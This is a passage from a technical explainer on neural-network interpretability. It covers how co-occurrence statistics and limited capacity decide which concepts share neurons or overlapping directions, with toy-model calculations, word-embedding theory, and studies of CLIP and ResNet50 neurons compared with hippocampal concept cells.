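The same arithmetic can rank the many ways a real network could pair its concepts. Suppose two neurons must hold Aniston, Kudrow, HTTP requests and Korean text, each present in 1% of texts. Aniston and Kudrow have a $q$ of 0.3, and all other pairs are independent. Putting the two actresses on one neuron and the remaining two concepts on the second gives a loss of 0.006 + 0.0002 = 0.0062. Pairing each actress with an unrelated concept gives a total loss of 0.0004, about a fifteenth as much. This predicts that concepts that rarely occur together should share a neuron.

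This pushes training strongly toward separating associated concepts but only weakly toward one unrelated partner over another. Aniston can share a neuron with a concept that never appears with her at no penalty, while sharing with one that appears independently of her carries a penalty of 0.0002, so the resulting pairs might look random.

Separating associated concepts also matters less when both are rare. Two names that each appear in one text in 10,000, and occur together 64 times as often as chance, have the same pointwise mutual information as Aniston and Kudrow on the web pages. But their $q$ is only 0.0064, so storing them in opposite directions adds only about one seventy-eighth as much loss as dropping one. The score that De Falco and colleagues used for patients is therefore a poor guide to how much loss sharing adds in a network.

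This example doesn't carry over directly to a language model's neurons, because the toy neuron can hold a negative number and a ReLU neuron can't. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second version with a ReLU on the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, the neurons went from representing one feature each to representing several as the features became rarer. But training can undo the effect of the extra ReLU. For example, if the hidden neurons have constants of their own, training makes those constants positive so that the ReLU never cuts anything off. The theory is therefore better supported on which directions overlap than on which features will share a neuron.

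### Correlated and anticorrelated features

Elhage and colleagues found that in a network with 400 equally important, independent features and 30 dimensions, the features tended to form small groups, with each group at right angles to the others. Some groups were opposite pairs in one dimension, and others were triangles in two dimensions or tetrahedra in three. Scherlis and colleagues, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), describe such sharing as giving each feature a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets half a dimension in an opposite pair and two thirds in a triangle, and the fractions can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

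In *Toy Models and Tegum Products*, Jermyn (2022) explains the groups as a trade-off. Splitting the space into separate parts leaves most pairs of features with no interference, but crowds the features within each part. Spreading every feature across the whole space produces milder interference between far more pairs. In a comment on Jermyn's post, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reasons that interference between correlated features is much more harmful. Features in a group can therefore overlap heavily with little harm if they rarely occur together.

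Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of correlation directly. In their correlated sets, all features were present or absent together, though with independent values. In their anticorrelated sets, at most one feature was present at a time.

When there was room, training put correlated features at right angles. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set were nearly at right angles even though the network as a whole was in superposition. Another network had three dimensions for two sets of three correlated features, and training often left each feature pointing in the opposite direction to one from the other set. Anticorrelated features tended to overlap, usually in opposite directions. These results agree with the two-concept calculation.

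An even better test uses features that are common but never occur together. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes a two-dimensional network in which each feature appeared in about half of the inputs. Storing independent features this common in opposite directions would have no benefit, but these features were anticorrelated, and the network stored them in opposite pairs. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, also found opposite pairs of anticorrelated features when they gave a network six to ten dimensions for twelve features.

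When space is too tight for correlated features to all be at right angles, training places them close together, so that they interfere positively. Elhage and colleagues trained a two-dimensional network on three pairs of correlated features. When the features were very rare, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side, 60 degrees apart.

As the features became more common, each correlated pair merged. For two correlated features $a$ and $b$, the network stored only their principal component, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and discarded the difference between them. If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.3, for example, the network rebuilds both as 0.6. The merged direction responds to two associated things. The capacity account therefore predicts unrelated partners only while there is enough room to keep related features apart.

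Elhage and colleagues also point out that correlations in the data strongly affect which features share a neuron, so models trained on the same text might group the same features. Finding the same combination in several models would therefore not show that its members are associated. If features shared neurons at random, the groupings would differ between separately trained models, and researchers could detect polysemantic neurons by comparing them.

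### How short is space?

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) assume that at most $k$ of $F$ possible features are present at once. They prove that a layer needs no more than roughly $k^2\log F$ neurons for a fixed set of linear readings to recover every feature's value to a given accuracy. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but doubling $k$ requires about four times as many neurons.

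The proof keeps the overlap between any two directions below $\varepsilon/k$, so that $k$ features together add at most $\varepsilon$ of interference. Garg and colleagues also prove that no other arrangement can do much better. A more complicated, nonlinear decoder needs only about $k\log(F/k)$ neurons, but adding a constant and an activation function to each linear reading barely reduces the number of neurons needed.

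These bounds cover the worst combination of features, and ordinary inputs are easier. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that about $k\log F$ neurons are enough to read the features of a typical input linearly. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find a similar gap in the toy model when features are either present or absent. With 50 features in 25 dimensions and the directions spread as evenly as possible, their theorem guarantees that the network can identify any three features present together, and they show an example in which it identifies six.

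Their paper opens with the neuron that responded to both Aniston and Kudrow. But the paper's result for typical inputs assumes that features occur independently, and co-stars tend to appear together.

Training also has to find these arrangements. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model on 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 present at a time. Narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions but dropped the rest, although nothing distinguished the dropped features from the stored ones. Networks above a critical width stored every feature. That width grows in proportion to $E\log(n/E)$, where $n$ is the total number of features and $E$ is the average number present. Here the expression equals about 265. Guo and colleagues derive it by comparing the error from dropping a feature with the error from storing it, as in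 the two-concept example. Only the second error depends on width, and it falls as the network gets wider.

A layer can represent exponentially many features only while the number present at once stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues note that if every feature has the same frequency, adding features also increases the number present, and the number that fits grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Capacity also depends on what the layer has to compute. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) considers layers that detect whether several features are all present. In very wide layers, a poor choice of one constant reduces the number of features from $F$ to $F^{1/4}$, which would turn a million into about 32.

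Space is therefore short mainly for features that are present at the same time, so co-occurrence is central to the capacity account. However, the theorems assume either independent features or arbitrary combinations, so they help to estimate how many features fit but not which ones should share a neuron.

Garg and colleagues also show that overlapping directions don't always interfere. The toy model uses the same direction to store and to read a feature, but a language model doesn't have to. In the plane used earlier, Aniston lies along (0.8, 0.6) and Kudrow along (1, 0). Reading Aniston along (0, 5/3) gives 1 for her and 0 for Kudrow, and reading Kudrow along (1, −4/3) gives 1 for her and 0 for Aniston. Adding a third feature to the same plane causes interference. The Eiffel Tower, at (−0.6, 0.8), adds 1.33 to the reading for Aniston. Two associated features can therefore overlap heavily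 without interfering if no other feature is stored in the same plane.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

A neuron can respond to unrelated things even when the network has plenty of room. One cause is that the features don't line up with the neurons, as with Aniston and the Eiffel Tower in the plane. This is surprising in a layer with a ReLU, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives training a reason to align features with neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests that training often stops at a good solution rather than the best one. Mixing two features that rarely occur together rarely causes an error, so there is little pressure to separate them.

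Some calculations also require mixing. The same post describes a network with four ReLU neurons that learned to multiply two independent numbers. It used approximately this identity:

$$xy=\tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right]$$

A neuron that responds to $x+y$ fires when either number is large, so it looks polysemantic to anyone who varies one number at a time. This happens even though the network has four neurons for only two inputs, so it isn't short of space. As with the neuron tuned to size, whether the neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which features the observer lists.

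In a compositional code, the combination of active neurons identifies an item. Elhage and colleagues discuss an example with four shapes in four colours, which makes 16 items. Four on-off neurons have 16 possible combinations, one for each item, and each neuron is on for eight items. Whether this is superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If each item is a feature, there are 16 features and only four neurons. But if two neurons encode shape and two encode colour, there are only four features, and each has its own neuron.

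Such a code works well only if the network never has to represent two items at once, because it could not separate the neurons active for a red triangle from those active for a blue square. The post also mentions more extreme codes that use the digits of a number to look up memorised answers, but these often need weights so precise that training is unlikely to find them.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that polysemanticity can also arise by accident, even in networks with at least one neuron for every feature. Weights start out random, so one neuron happens to respond to dogs, say, more strongly than the others do, and training strengthens that response. A penalty on activity, or noise in the neurons, then pushes the network to represent dogs with that neuron alone. If the same neuron also started with the strongest response to aeroplanes, it may end up representing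 both.

With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, two features start on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. In half of these cases they have opposite signs, so the ReLU removes the interference and the overlap can survive. With about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, this gives roughly $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 neurons in a network of 256 and 4 in a network of 4,096. The counts in Lecomte and colleagues' experiments were close to the formula's predictions.

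The training inputs, however, never contained two features at once, so this accidental sharing did no harm. If dogs and aeroplanes sometimes appeared together, training would tend to separate them. Accidental sharing should therefore persist mostly between features that rarely occur together, which are also the features that should share a neuron under the capacity account.

Varying a network's width is one way to distinguish the two causes of sharing. Sharing caused by a shortage of neurons should disappear once the network is wide enough for every feature to have its own, while accidental sharing should decline gradually and continue well past that width. This test works in a toy model because the experimenters know how many features there are, which nobody knows for a language model.

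## Can superposition itself bring related concepts together?

In the calculation with two concepts and one neuron, the network could drop one concept or store the two in opposite directions. Neither option works well for concepts that usually occur together. The network could instead store both in the same direction, as Elhage and colleagues' networks sometimes did with correlated pairs.

### Two co-stars in one direction

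Suppose each concept has a weight of $1/\sqrt2$, so its squared weight is one half. The neuron holds the sum of the two concepts divided by $\sqrt2$, and the network multiplies this by the same weight to read either one. Both outputs are therefore half the sum:

| Concepts present | Neuron | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Only one | 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
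| Both | 1.41 | (1, 1) | 0 |

As before, each concept is present with probability $p$, and $q$ is the chance that the second is present when the first is. Exactly one is present with probability $2p(1-q)$, so the expected error is $p(1-q)$. Opposite directions give $2pq$, which is larger once $q$ exceeds one third. For two concepts that each appear in 1% of texts, the errors are:

| $q$ | Drop one concept | Opposite directions | Same direction |
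|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

If 60% of the texts that mention Aniston also mention Kudrow, the network should merge the two into one neuron. An experimenter would then see a neuron that fires to either actress and twice as strongly to both together. As in the associative account, the neuron responds to both actresses because they occur together. But the network merged them because this was the most efficient way to use one neuron, and it can no longer distinguish between them when only one is present.

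Equal weights suit concepts that are equally common. In the web-page example, 1% of pages mention Aniston, 0.2% mention Kudrow and 0.128% mention both. Equal weights would give an error of 0.0047, more than twice the 0.002 from dropping Kudrow. Weights of about 0.99 for Aniston and 0.15 for Kudrow lower the error to 0.0018. This makes an Aniston neuron that also responds weakly to Kudrow. When a page mentions only Aniston, the reading for Kudrow is 0.15, close to the 12.8% chance that a page that mentions Aniston also mentions Kudrow.

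Whether merging related concepts gives the lowest error also depends on which other pairings are available. In the earlier example, two neurons had to represent Aniston, Kudrow, HTTP requests and Korean text, each present in 1% of texts. Pairing each actress with an unrelated concept gave a total error of 0.0004, and merging the actresses beats this only if $q$ is above 98%. With only one neuron for all four concepts, merging the actresses is better even at $q=0.3$. Storing both actresses in one direction and HTTP requests in the other, and dropping Korean text, gives an error of about 0.017, compared with about 0.020 for storing Aniston opposite HTTP requests and dropping Kudrow and Korean text.

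Two concepts that share a direction need not be related, though. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath in which two important features share a direction even though they are independent, provided both are common. The formulas above give a similar result. For independent concepts, $q$ equals $p$, so sharing a direction works better than using opposite directions once each concept is present more than a third of the time.

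### Compressing real text

Prieto and colleagues tested whether real text contains enough correlation for this to matter. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each sample records only which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained Elhage and colleagues' toy model, which had far fewer dimensions than words, on about 1.6 million of these samples.

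In this set-up, called Bag-of-Words Superposition, each word is a feature, so the features are known, and the correlations between them come from real writing. The compressed layer has no activation function, so its axes have no special role. The results therefore show which words' directions overlap, but not which words would share a neuron in a language model.

Each word's reading again combines its own signal with interference from the other words present, which earlier work treated mostly as noise for the ReLU to remove. To show how interference can help, Prieto and colleagues consider a network without a ReLU. With each word's average subtracted, the interference $I_i$ in the reading of word $i$ is

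$$I_i=(1-\|w_i\|^2)\,f_i-\varepsilon_i$$

where $f_i$ is the word's true value, $\|w_i\|^2$ is its squared weight and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. If the data vary in no more independent ways than the layer has dimensions, the best network has no error, and interference supplies exactly what the signal lacks. Two co-stars who always appear together are the simplest case. Each has a squared weight of one half, so half of each reading comes from the woman herself and half from her co-star. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

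They also classify features by the kind of decoder that can recover them. A feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with those of other features and a linear decoder can still recover its value to a chosen accuracy. It is in non-linear superposition if recovering it to that accuracy takes a non-linear decoder, such as one with a ReLU. They measure accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variance in a feature's value that the decoder accounts for.

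The two-concept example contains both kinds. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear decoder can't exceed an $R^2$ of 0.5 for independent concepts stored in opposite directions, however rare the concepts are. With a ReLU, $R^2$ is 0.99 when each concept is present 1% of the time. For concepts stored in the same direction with $q=0.9$, a linear decoder reaches 0.95.

### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

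In Wikipedia passages, January appears with February and December more often than with August. Prieto and colleagues plotted the months' directions in a 1,000-dimensional network along the two dimensions in which they varied most. The months formed a circle in calendar order. Plotting the raw word lists the same way gave the same circle, so the network seems to have taken it from the data.

A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although none of their directions were at right angles to each other. The circle is the part of the representation that the months share. It can't be the whole representation, because the decoder could not recover twelve separately varying words from only two dimensions.

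Seasonal words lie near the months they occur with, so December adds to the reading for "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, as in a list of dates, their contributions nearly cancel out and don't produce a false reading for "Christmas". When "Christmas" is the only word in the sample, the network gives it a reading of only 0.2, though the correct value is 1. The reading was more accurate in context than alone in 81% of the held-out samples that contained the word.

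The figure for "Beatles" was also 81%. The network could barely reconstruct this word or the band members' surnames from samples that contained nothing else, but on ordinary text their $R^2$ was above 0.5. Context improved the reading of "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every sample, and words such as "barometric" contributed.

The ReLU and a negative constant help to stop the network from guessing "Beatles" whenever a passage mentions Lennon and McCartney. Suppose the word's own signal is 0.5, the context adds 0.6, and the constant is −0.6. The output is 0 for the word or the context alone, and 0.5 when both are present. The network therefore uses context to help recognise a word that is present, but it fails when the word appears in an unusual context.

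In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found 4,073 words in non-linear superposition and 522 in linear superposition, using 0.5 as the threshold for recovery. The 522 were the most frequent words. The remaining 5,405 words were in neither group, presumably because the network didn't represent them well enough.

These counts show that a linear decoder was not enough for most of the words that the network represented well. They don't show how many words benefit from their associates. A frequent word with a dimension almost to itself would count as in linear superposition, because a linear decoder can read it and its direction will overlap at least slightly with others. "Beatles" would not count, even though its context helps, because it also needs a ReLU to prevent false positives.

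### Tight bottlenecks and weight decay

Prieto and colleagues found constructive interference mainly in networks with few dimensions and in networks trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In their test with twelve features, one for each month, the opposite pairs described earlier appeared only with six or more dimensions. With fewer than six, the features' directions formed a circle, and with twelve, each month had its own dimension.

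A similar change occurred with real text. At 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters, such as sports, verbs and people's names. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the training included weight decay. Prieto and colleagues had a language model sort the 4,000 most frequent words into categories, corrected the categories by hand, and then coloured a two-dimensional map of the words by category. The evidence for the clusters is mainly these maps, so it is hard to say how strong the effect is.

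Weight decay favours merging because merging needs smaller weights. Giving two features opposite directions uses weights of 1 and −1, whose squares add up to 2. Giving both features the same direction uses two equal weights whose squares add up to 1. At $q=0.3$, opposite directions have a slightly lower error, 0.006 against 0.007. A penalty of 0.002 per unit of squared weight raises the totals to 0.010 and 0.009, so merging becomes better. In a large network, filtering out interference takes about one unit of squared weight for each feature represented, while the best linear compression takes only one for each dimension.

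*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports what looks like the opposite effect. Its toy model, which imitates the sparsity and uneven frequencies of language, showed strong superposition when weight decay was small, representing nearly every feature. When weight decay was large, it represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. The two results are compatible if the toy model's features have no strong associations, because a network pushed to keep its weights small can merge associated features but has to drop unrelated ones.

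Clusters also formed among words that the network reconstructed badly, with an $R^2$ below 0.3. At 200 dimensions, the science words already formed separate groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network could only partly recover many of them. It had learned which words a word tends to occur with before it could represent the word itself. A direction that lies among astronomy words may therefore carry little information about which word it represents.

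Prieto and colleagues say their set-up is intentionally simple and doesn't capture the full richness of a language model's representations. They have no complete mathematical account of when constructive interference or filtering dominates, and they leave networks with separate weights for storing and reading to future work. They found similar clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, but they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far rather than to predict the next word, as a language model does.

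A circle or a map can also appear without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, with each pair of cities appearing only once. The task required the cities' coordinates, so the network learned them and the cities formed a map. Related things can end up close together because the network computes with a property they share, even if they never occur together.

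### Incidental and structural interference

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, name two kinds of interference between features that share dimensions. Interference is incidental if the features are unrelated and rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. It is structural if the overlap reflects a relationship in the data, such as the order of the days of the week. They argue that researchers should try to undo incidental interference but preserve structural interference.

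Their illustration has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. A method that returns a list of five separate directions loses this arrangement.

To recover it, Ivanov and colleagues use the matrix $F=WW^{\top}$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. Multiplying certain vectors by $F$ changes only their length. Those scaled by the same factor form an eigenspace. Different eigenspaces are at right angles to each other, so features in one don't interfere with features in another. In the example, the plane is an eigenspace with a factor of 1.5, and the line is an eigenspace with a factor of 2.

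Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. The features' shares of a dimension added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions. They prove that when the two are exactly equal, each feature lies within just one eigenspace, so the features divide into separate groups.

The experiments show that such groups form, but they don't help distinguish structural from incidental interference. The features in these networks were independent, so none of the groups reflected a relationship in the data. Elhage and colleagues also found triangles in a plane among unrelated features. If rock, paper and scissors formed a triangle in a language model, it could be because they belong to one game or because triangles pack features efficiently. Ivanov and colleagues also acknowledge that they have confirmed only in toy models that features use all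 the available capacity.

To tell the two kinds apart, we need to know how features occur as well as how their directions are arranged. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine the two in a measure called effective interference:

$$I_{ij}=\rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap between two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when both are active. If two directions overlap by 0.8, are both active in 1% of texts, and have strengths whose average product is 2 in those texts, the measure is 0.016. If they are never active together, the measure is 0 whatever their overlap.

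Costa and Tolooshams applied this to sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. In autoencoders with separate weights for reading and writing, pairwise interactions between latents made up roughly 40% to 50% of the reconstruction's average squared size, counting both positive and negative ones. The positive interactions outweighed the negative ones by 15 to 25 percentage points. In autoencoders that had to use the same weights for both, with no constants, latents that were often active together stayed nearly at right angles to each other.

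The measure therefore depends partly on the design of the autoencoder, and it describes the autoencoder's latents, which may not match the model's own features. Costa and Tolooshams call any positive interaction constructive, but they caution that such an interaction doesn't necessarily improve the reconstruction. Prieto and colleagues, by contrast, could compare each reading in their experiments with the correct value.

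### How co-occurrence shapes word vectors

Co-occurrence can also give related words overlapping directions when dimensions aren't scarce. Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns an embedding for each word by predicting which words appear near it. As Prieto and colleagues note, Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that a common version of word2vec implicitly factorises a table of pointwise mutual information, meaning it fits vectors so that their dot products match the table's entries, apart from a constant. The more often two words occur together relative to chance, the larger the dot product of their vectors.

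Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a closely related table with the entries

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P(i,j)-P(i)P(j)}{\tfrac12\left[P(i,j)+P(i)P(j)\right]}$$

Each entry is close to the pair's pointwise mutual information (in natural logarithms) when the pair occurs together about as often as chance predicts, but falls below it for strong associates. Aniston and Kudrow appeared together 64 times as often as chance in the web example, so their pointwise mutual information is 4.16, but their entry is only 1.94. A pair that appeared together 16 times as often as chance would have an entry of 1.76. Because entries can't exceed 2, close and very close associates have similar entries.

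Under the theory's simplifying assumptions, the product of two words' vectors equals their entry in the table if the embeddings have enough dimensions. The vectors for Aniston and Kudrow then overlap even if there is a dimension for every word. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, by contrast, overlap disappears as the number of dimensions approaches the number of words, because those networks are trained only to rebuild their input. Word2vec is trained to predict a word's neighbours, and the overlap helps with that task.

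With fewer dimensions, word embeddings keep only the strongest patterns in the table. Karkada and colleagues derived these patterns for the months of the year. They assumed that how much more often than chance two months occur together depends only on the time between them, which is approximately true of Wikipedia. Under this assumption, the embeddings must vary as waves over the year. The slowest wave, which completes one cycle per year, arranges the months in a circle, and faster waves add ripples to it. The researchers found the predicted shapes in word embeddings and in large language models.

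The circle also remained when they removed every co-occurrence of two months from the table. Other words can supply the order, since "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. Two words can therefore overlap because they share associates, even if they never appear together. Two actresses might be close in a model's activation space because both appear in texts about sitcoms, even if no text mentions both.

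The same kind of argument can explain how categories arise. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in a taxonomy, such as "tree" and "plant", occur together more often than distant ones. They prove that the strongest patterns in an idealised table of these co-occurrences separate the broadest categories, such as plants and animals, and that weaker ones separate narrower categories, such as birds and fish. They confirm this in word2vec and find a very similar structure in the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to choose its next word.

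*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". In its model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. Changing "feminine" therefore has the same effect on which words appear nearby, whether or not the word is royal.

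This makes it harder to distinguish association from shared category. In a patient, experimenters can look for a neuron that responds to two associated people but not to others in their category. In text, members of a category tend to occur together and with the same other words. Association and shared category therefore affect the same co-occurrence counts, and an overlap between "owl" and "eagle" could come from either.

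### Which part of the link to the hippocampus is inference?

De Falco and colleagues also based their web association score on pointwise mutual information, which they note linguists have used to search for synonyms. Versions of the same statistic therefore predict which pictures tend to share a neuron in a patient and which words have overlapping vectors in word2vec. Some parts of this connection have stronger evidence than others.

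The mathematical link between co-occurrence and embeddings is proven for word2vec and similar methods. Researchers have found matching shapes in large language models, but the proofs don't cover these models, which also change a word's representation with context. For example, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. In the hippocampus, the web score predicted shared responses in De Falco and colleagues' recordings but not in Cao and colleagues' recordings with faces.

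None of these studies compared the same pairs of concepts in patients and in a model, so it is an inference that related concepts share responses in neurons and in models for the same reason. De Falco and colleagues used web text only as a stand-in for what patients associate, whereas word2vec learns from text directly. A patient may associate two people after seeing them together once, but the embedding theory describes statistics from a very large collection of text. A shared statistic may only mean that the things people connect in memory also appear together in what they write.

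### Tests that could separate the accounts

A unit that responds to related things is consistent with both the associative and the capacity accounts, because a network that is short of space can also bring associates together. The capacity account as stated so far claims that concepts share a unit because space is short and that the overlap is harmful. In Prieto and colleagues' results, "Beatles" overlaps with the band members' names because the network is too narrow to give each word its own dimension, but the overlap usually makes the reading better. The first claim can therefore hold without the second, so the reason for an overlap and its effect need separate tests.

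Changing a model's width can help test why related concepts overlap. If they overlap only because space is limited, they should separate as the model gets wider. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the months separated at smaller widths than the Roman numerals, which are rarer. If related concepts overlap because this helps the model predict text, as in word2vec, they should still overlap in a wide model. However, a wider language model may also learn more features, so its space could be just as limited.

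Varying weight decay is another way to test this without changing the width. Researchers could train otherwise identical models with different amounts of weight decay and measure the overlap between concepts whose co-occurrence they know. If overlap grows mainly between concepts that often occur together as weight decay increases, the network is probably merging them because that keeps its weights smaller. Overlap that improves performance on the training task should depend less on weight decay. Researchers would also need to compare how well each model represents the concepts, since strong weight decay can make a model drop them.

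Researchers could test the effect by changing the representation of Kudrow so that it no longer overlaps with Aniston's, while keeping Kudrow's signal equally strong, and then running the model on texts that mention one actress, both or neither. If the overlap is only harmful, the model should make fewer errors. If it carries useful information, the model should get worse at recognising Kudrow in texts about both women, and perhaps become less likely to predict her in texts about Aniston alone. Removing an equally large overlap between two unrelated concepts would show how much damage the intervention does by itself.

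A change in direction might also have no effect, because a model can avoid the interference by storing a feature along one direction and reading it along another, as Garg and colleagues showed. Costa and Tolooshams found that autoencoders with separate reading and writing weights came close to doing this for latents that were often active together.

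## What do individual neurons in trained models respond to?

Toy networks can show which concepts could usefully share a neuron, but not which ones do in a model that people use. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known comparison of a trained model with concept cells. Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. They looked mainly at neurons in the last convolutional layer of the image network, so their findings concern pictures, including pictures of words.

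### Spider-Man, *Friends* and Donald Trump

One CLIP neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders and an image of the word "spider". In its summary of the work, OpenAI compared it to the Halle Berry neuron, which also responded to photographs, a drawing and a written name. Older image models had neurons that detected people, but the neuron that Goh and colleagues used for comparison responded only to photographs of faces, not to drawings or text.

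Goh and colleagues found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston in CLIP, but they did find one for the series *Friends* that fires for her. The neuron in the patient's hippocampus did not respond to most of the cast, so "cast of *Friends*" was a poor name for it. The CLIP neuron seems to represent the series, and Aniston is one of the things that activate it.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines a neuron in CLIP that responds to Donald Trump. The researchers collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand into categories, without seeing the activations. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. They then searched the web for photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone and took the neuron's median activation for each person. It responded most to Trump and more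 weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. drove its activation at least four standard deviations below zero. A hippocampal neuron can't have a negative firing rate, and the ReLU in CLIP turns negative activations into zero before the next step.

This is the study's closest equivalent to the association test in patients. Goh and colleagues write that the responses follow "an informal intuition" about how associated people are, but they had no independent association score, chose the people themselves and made this comparison for only one neuron. Pence and Trump are also older white men in suits, so appearance may explain some of the overlap, as it may for Aniston and Kudrow. Resemblance is less likely to explain another of their examples, a neuron for morning that also fires to pictures of breakfast.

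Some of these secondary responses help the model. A neuron that responds most to question marks helps match images with the word "curious", and one that responds to prisons helps match them with "persecuted". For several emotions, Goh and colleagues artificially raised the activation of the neuron that contributed most, and the score for the emotion word went up. But this kind of overlap can also cause errors. CLIP's finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. When Goh and colleagues printed "$$$" across 1,000 photographs of other things, the model classified 36% of them as piggy banks.

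### Why Goh and colleagues preferred "topic" to "concept"

Neuroscientists had already used the term "concept neurons", but Goh and colleagues worried that it would lead people to read too much into CLIP's neurons, and compared the neurons to topic features instead. A topic feature measures how closely an input relates to a subject, so it should respond to anything people mention in connection with that subject.

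One of their reasons is that the neurons respond to associated things. Another is that CLIP recognises many people who have no neuron of their own. It represents them with a combination of neurons, often including neurons for related people. For example, the Trump neuron helps represent Pence. Trump was the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. Places can lack a neuron too. According to OpenAI, CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron.

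They also fed the image network pictures of single words and treated the resulting activations as word embeddings. The nearest neighbours of "Jesus" included "Christ", "God" and "Bible", much as they would in an embedding learned from text. This is unsurprising because CLIP trains its image network to match images with captions, and features that represent what the captions are about help with that task.

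The first two reasons apply to concept cells as well as to CLIP's neurons. Concept cells also respond to associates, and many of them help represent each person. Those reasons count against the idea of one neuron per person, which neuroscientists also reject. The better argument for the term "topic" is that CLIP's neurons respond to such a broad range of things. The Spider-Man neuron also responds to heroes and villains from half a century of films and comics, and a neuron for Hitler responds to German food.

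Goh and colleagues also classified a sample of 50 neurons. They judged 38 to be interpretable and nine to be polysemantic, and could not interpret the other three. They reported "suspicious links" between the triggers of some polysemantic neurons. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. In both cases the words share a string of letters. Goh and colleagues suggest that the network may have confused such words early in training and never fully separated them, but they don't rule out coincidence.

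### Lipstick and wild boars

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) describe neurons that each respond to very different things, in combinations that shared letters don't explain. They studied ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs, and looked at the 100 images that most activated each of the 2,048 neurons in its second-to-last layer. Neuron 1929 responds to lipstick and wild boars, neuron 1381 to printed letters and orcas, and neuron 915 to badgers and to ketchup and mustard on a hot dog.

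Dreyer and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to more than one kind of thing. They used CLIP to represent each image as a list of numbers, divided each neuron's images into two groups, and compared the distances within and between the groups. A few hundred neurons had clearly separate groups, but most neurons appeared to respond to one kind of thing.

They then asked whether a neuron responds to two things for the same reason. For each image, they estimated how much each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributes to the activation of neuron $k$:

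$$R_i=A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here $A_i$ is the lower neuron's activation, and the derivative is how much $A_k$ changes when $A_i$ changes slightly. Suppose there are four lower neurons. If boars give contributions of (3, 2, 0, 0) and lipsticks give (0, 0, 4, 1), the neuron has two separate sources of input. If both give roughly (3, 2, 0, 0), the neuron is probably detecting something boars and lipsticks have in common.

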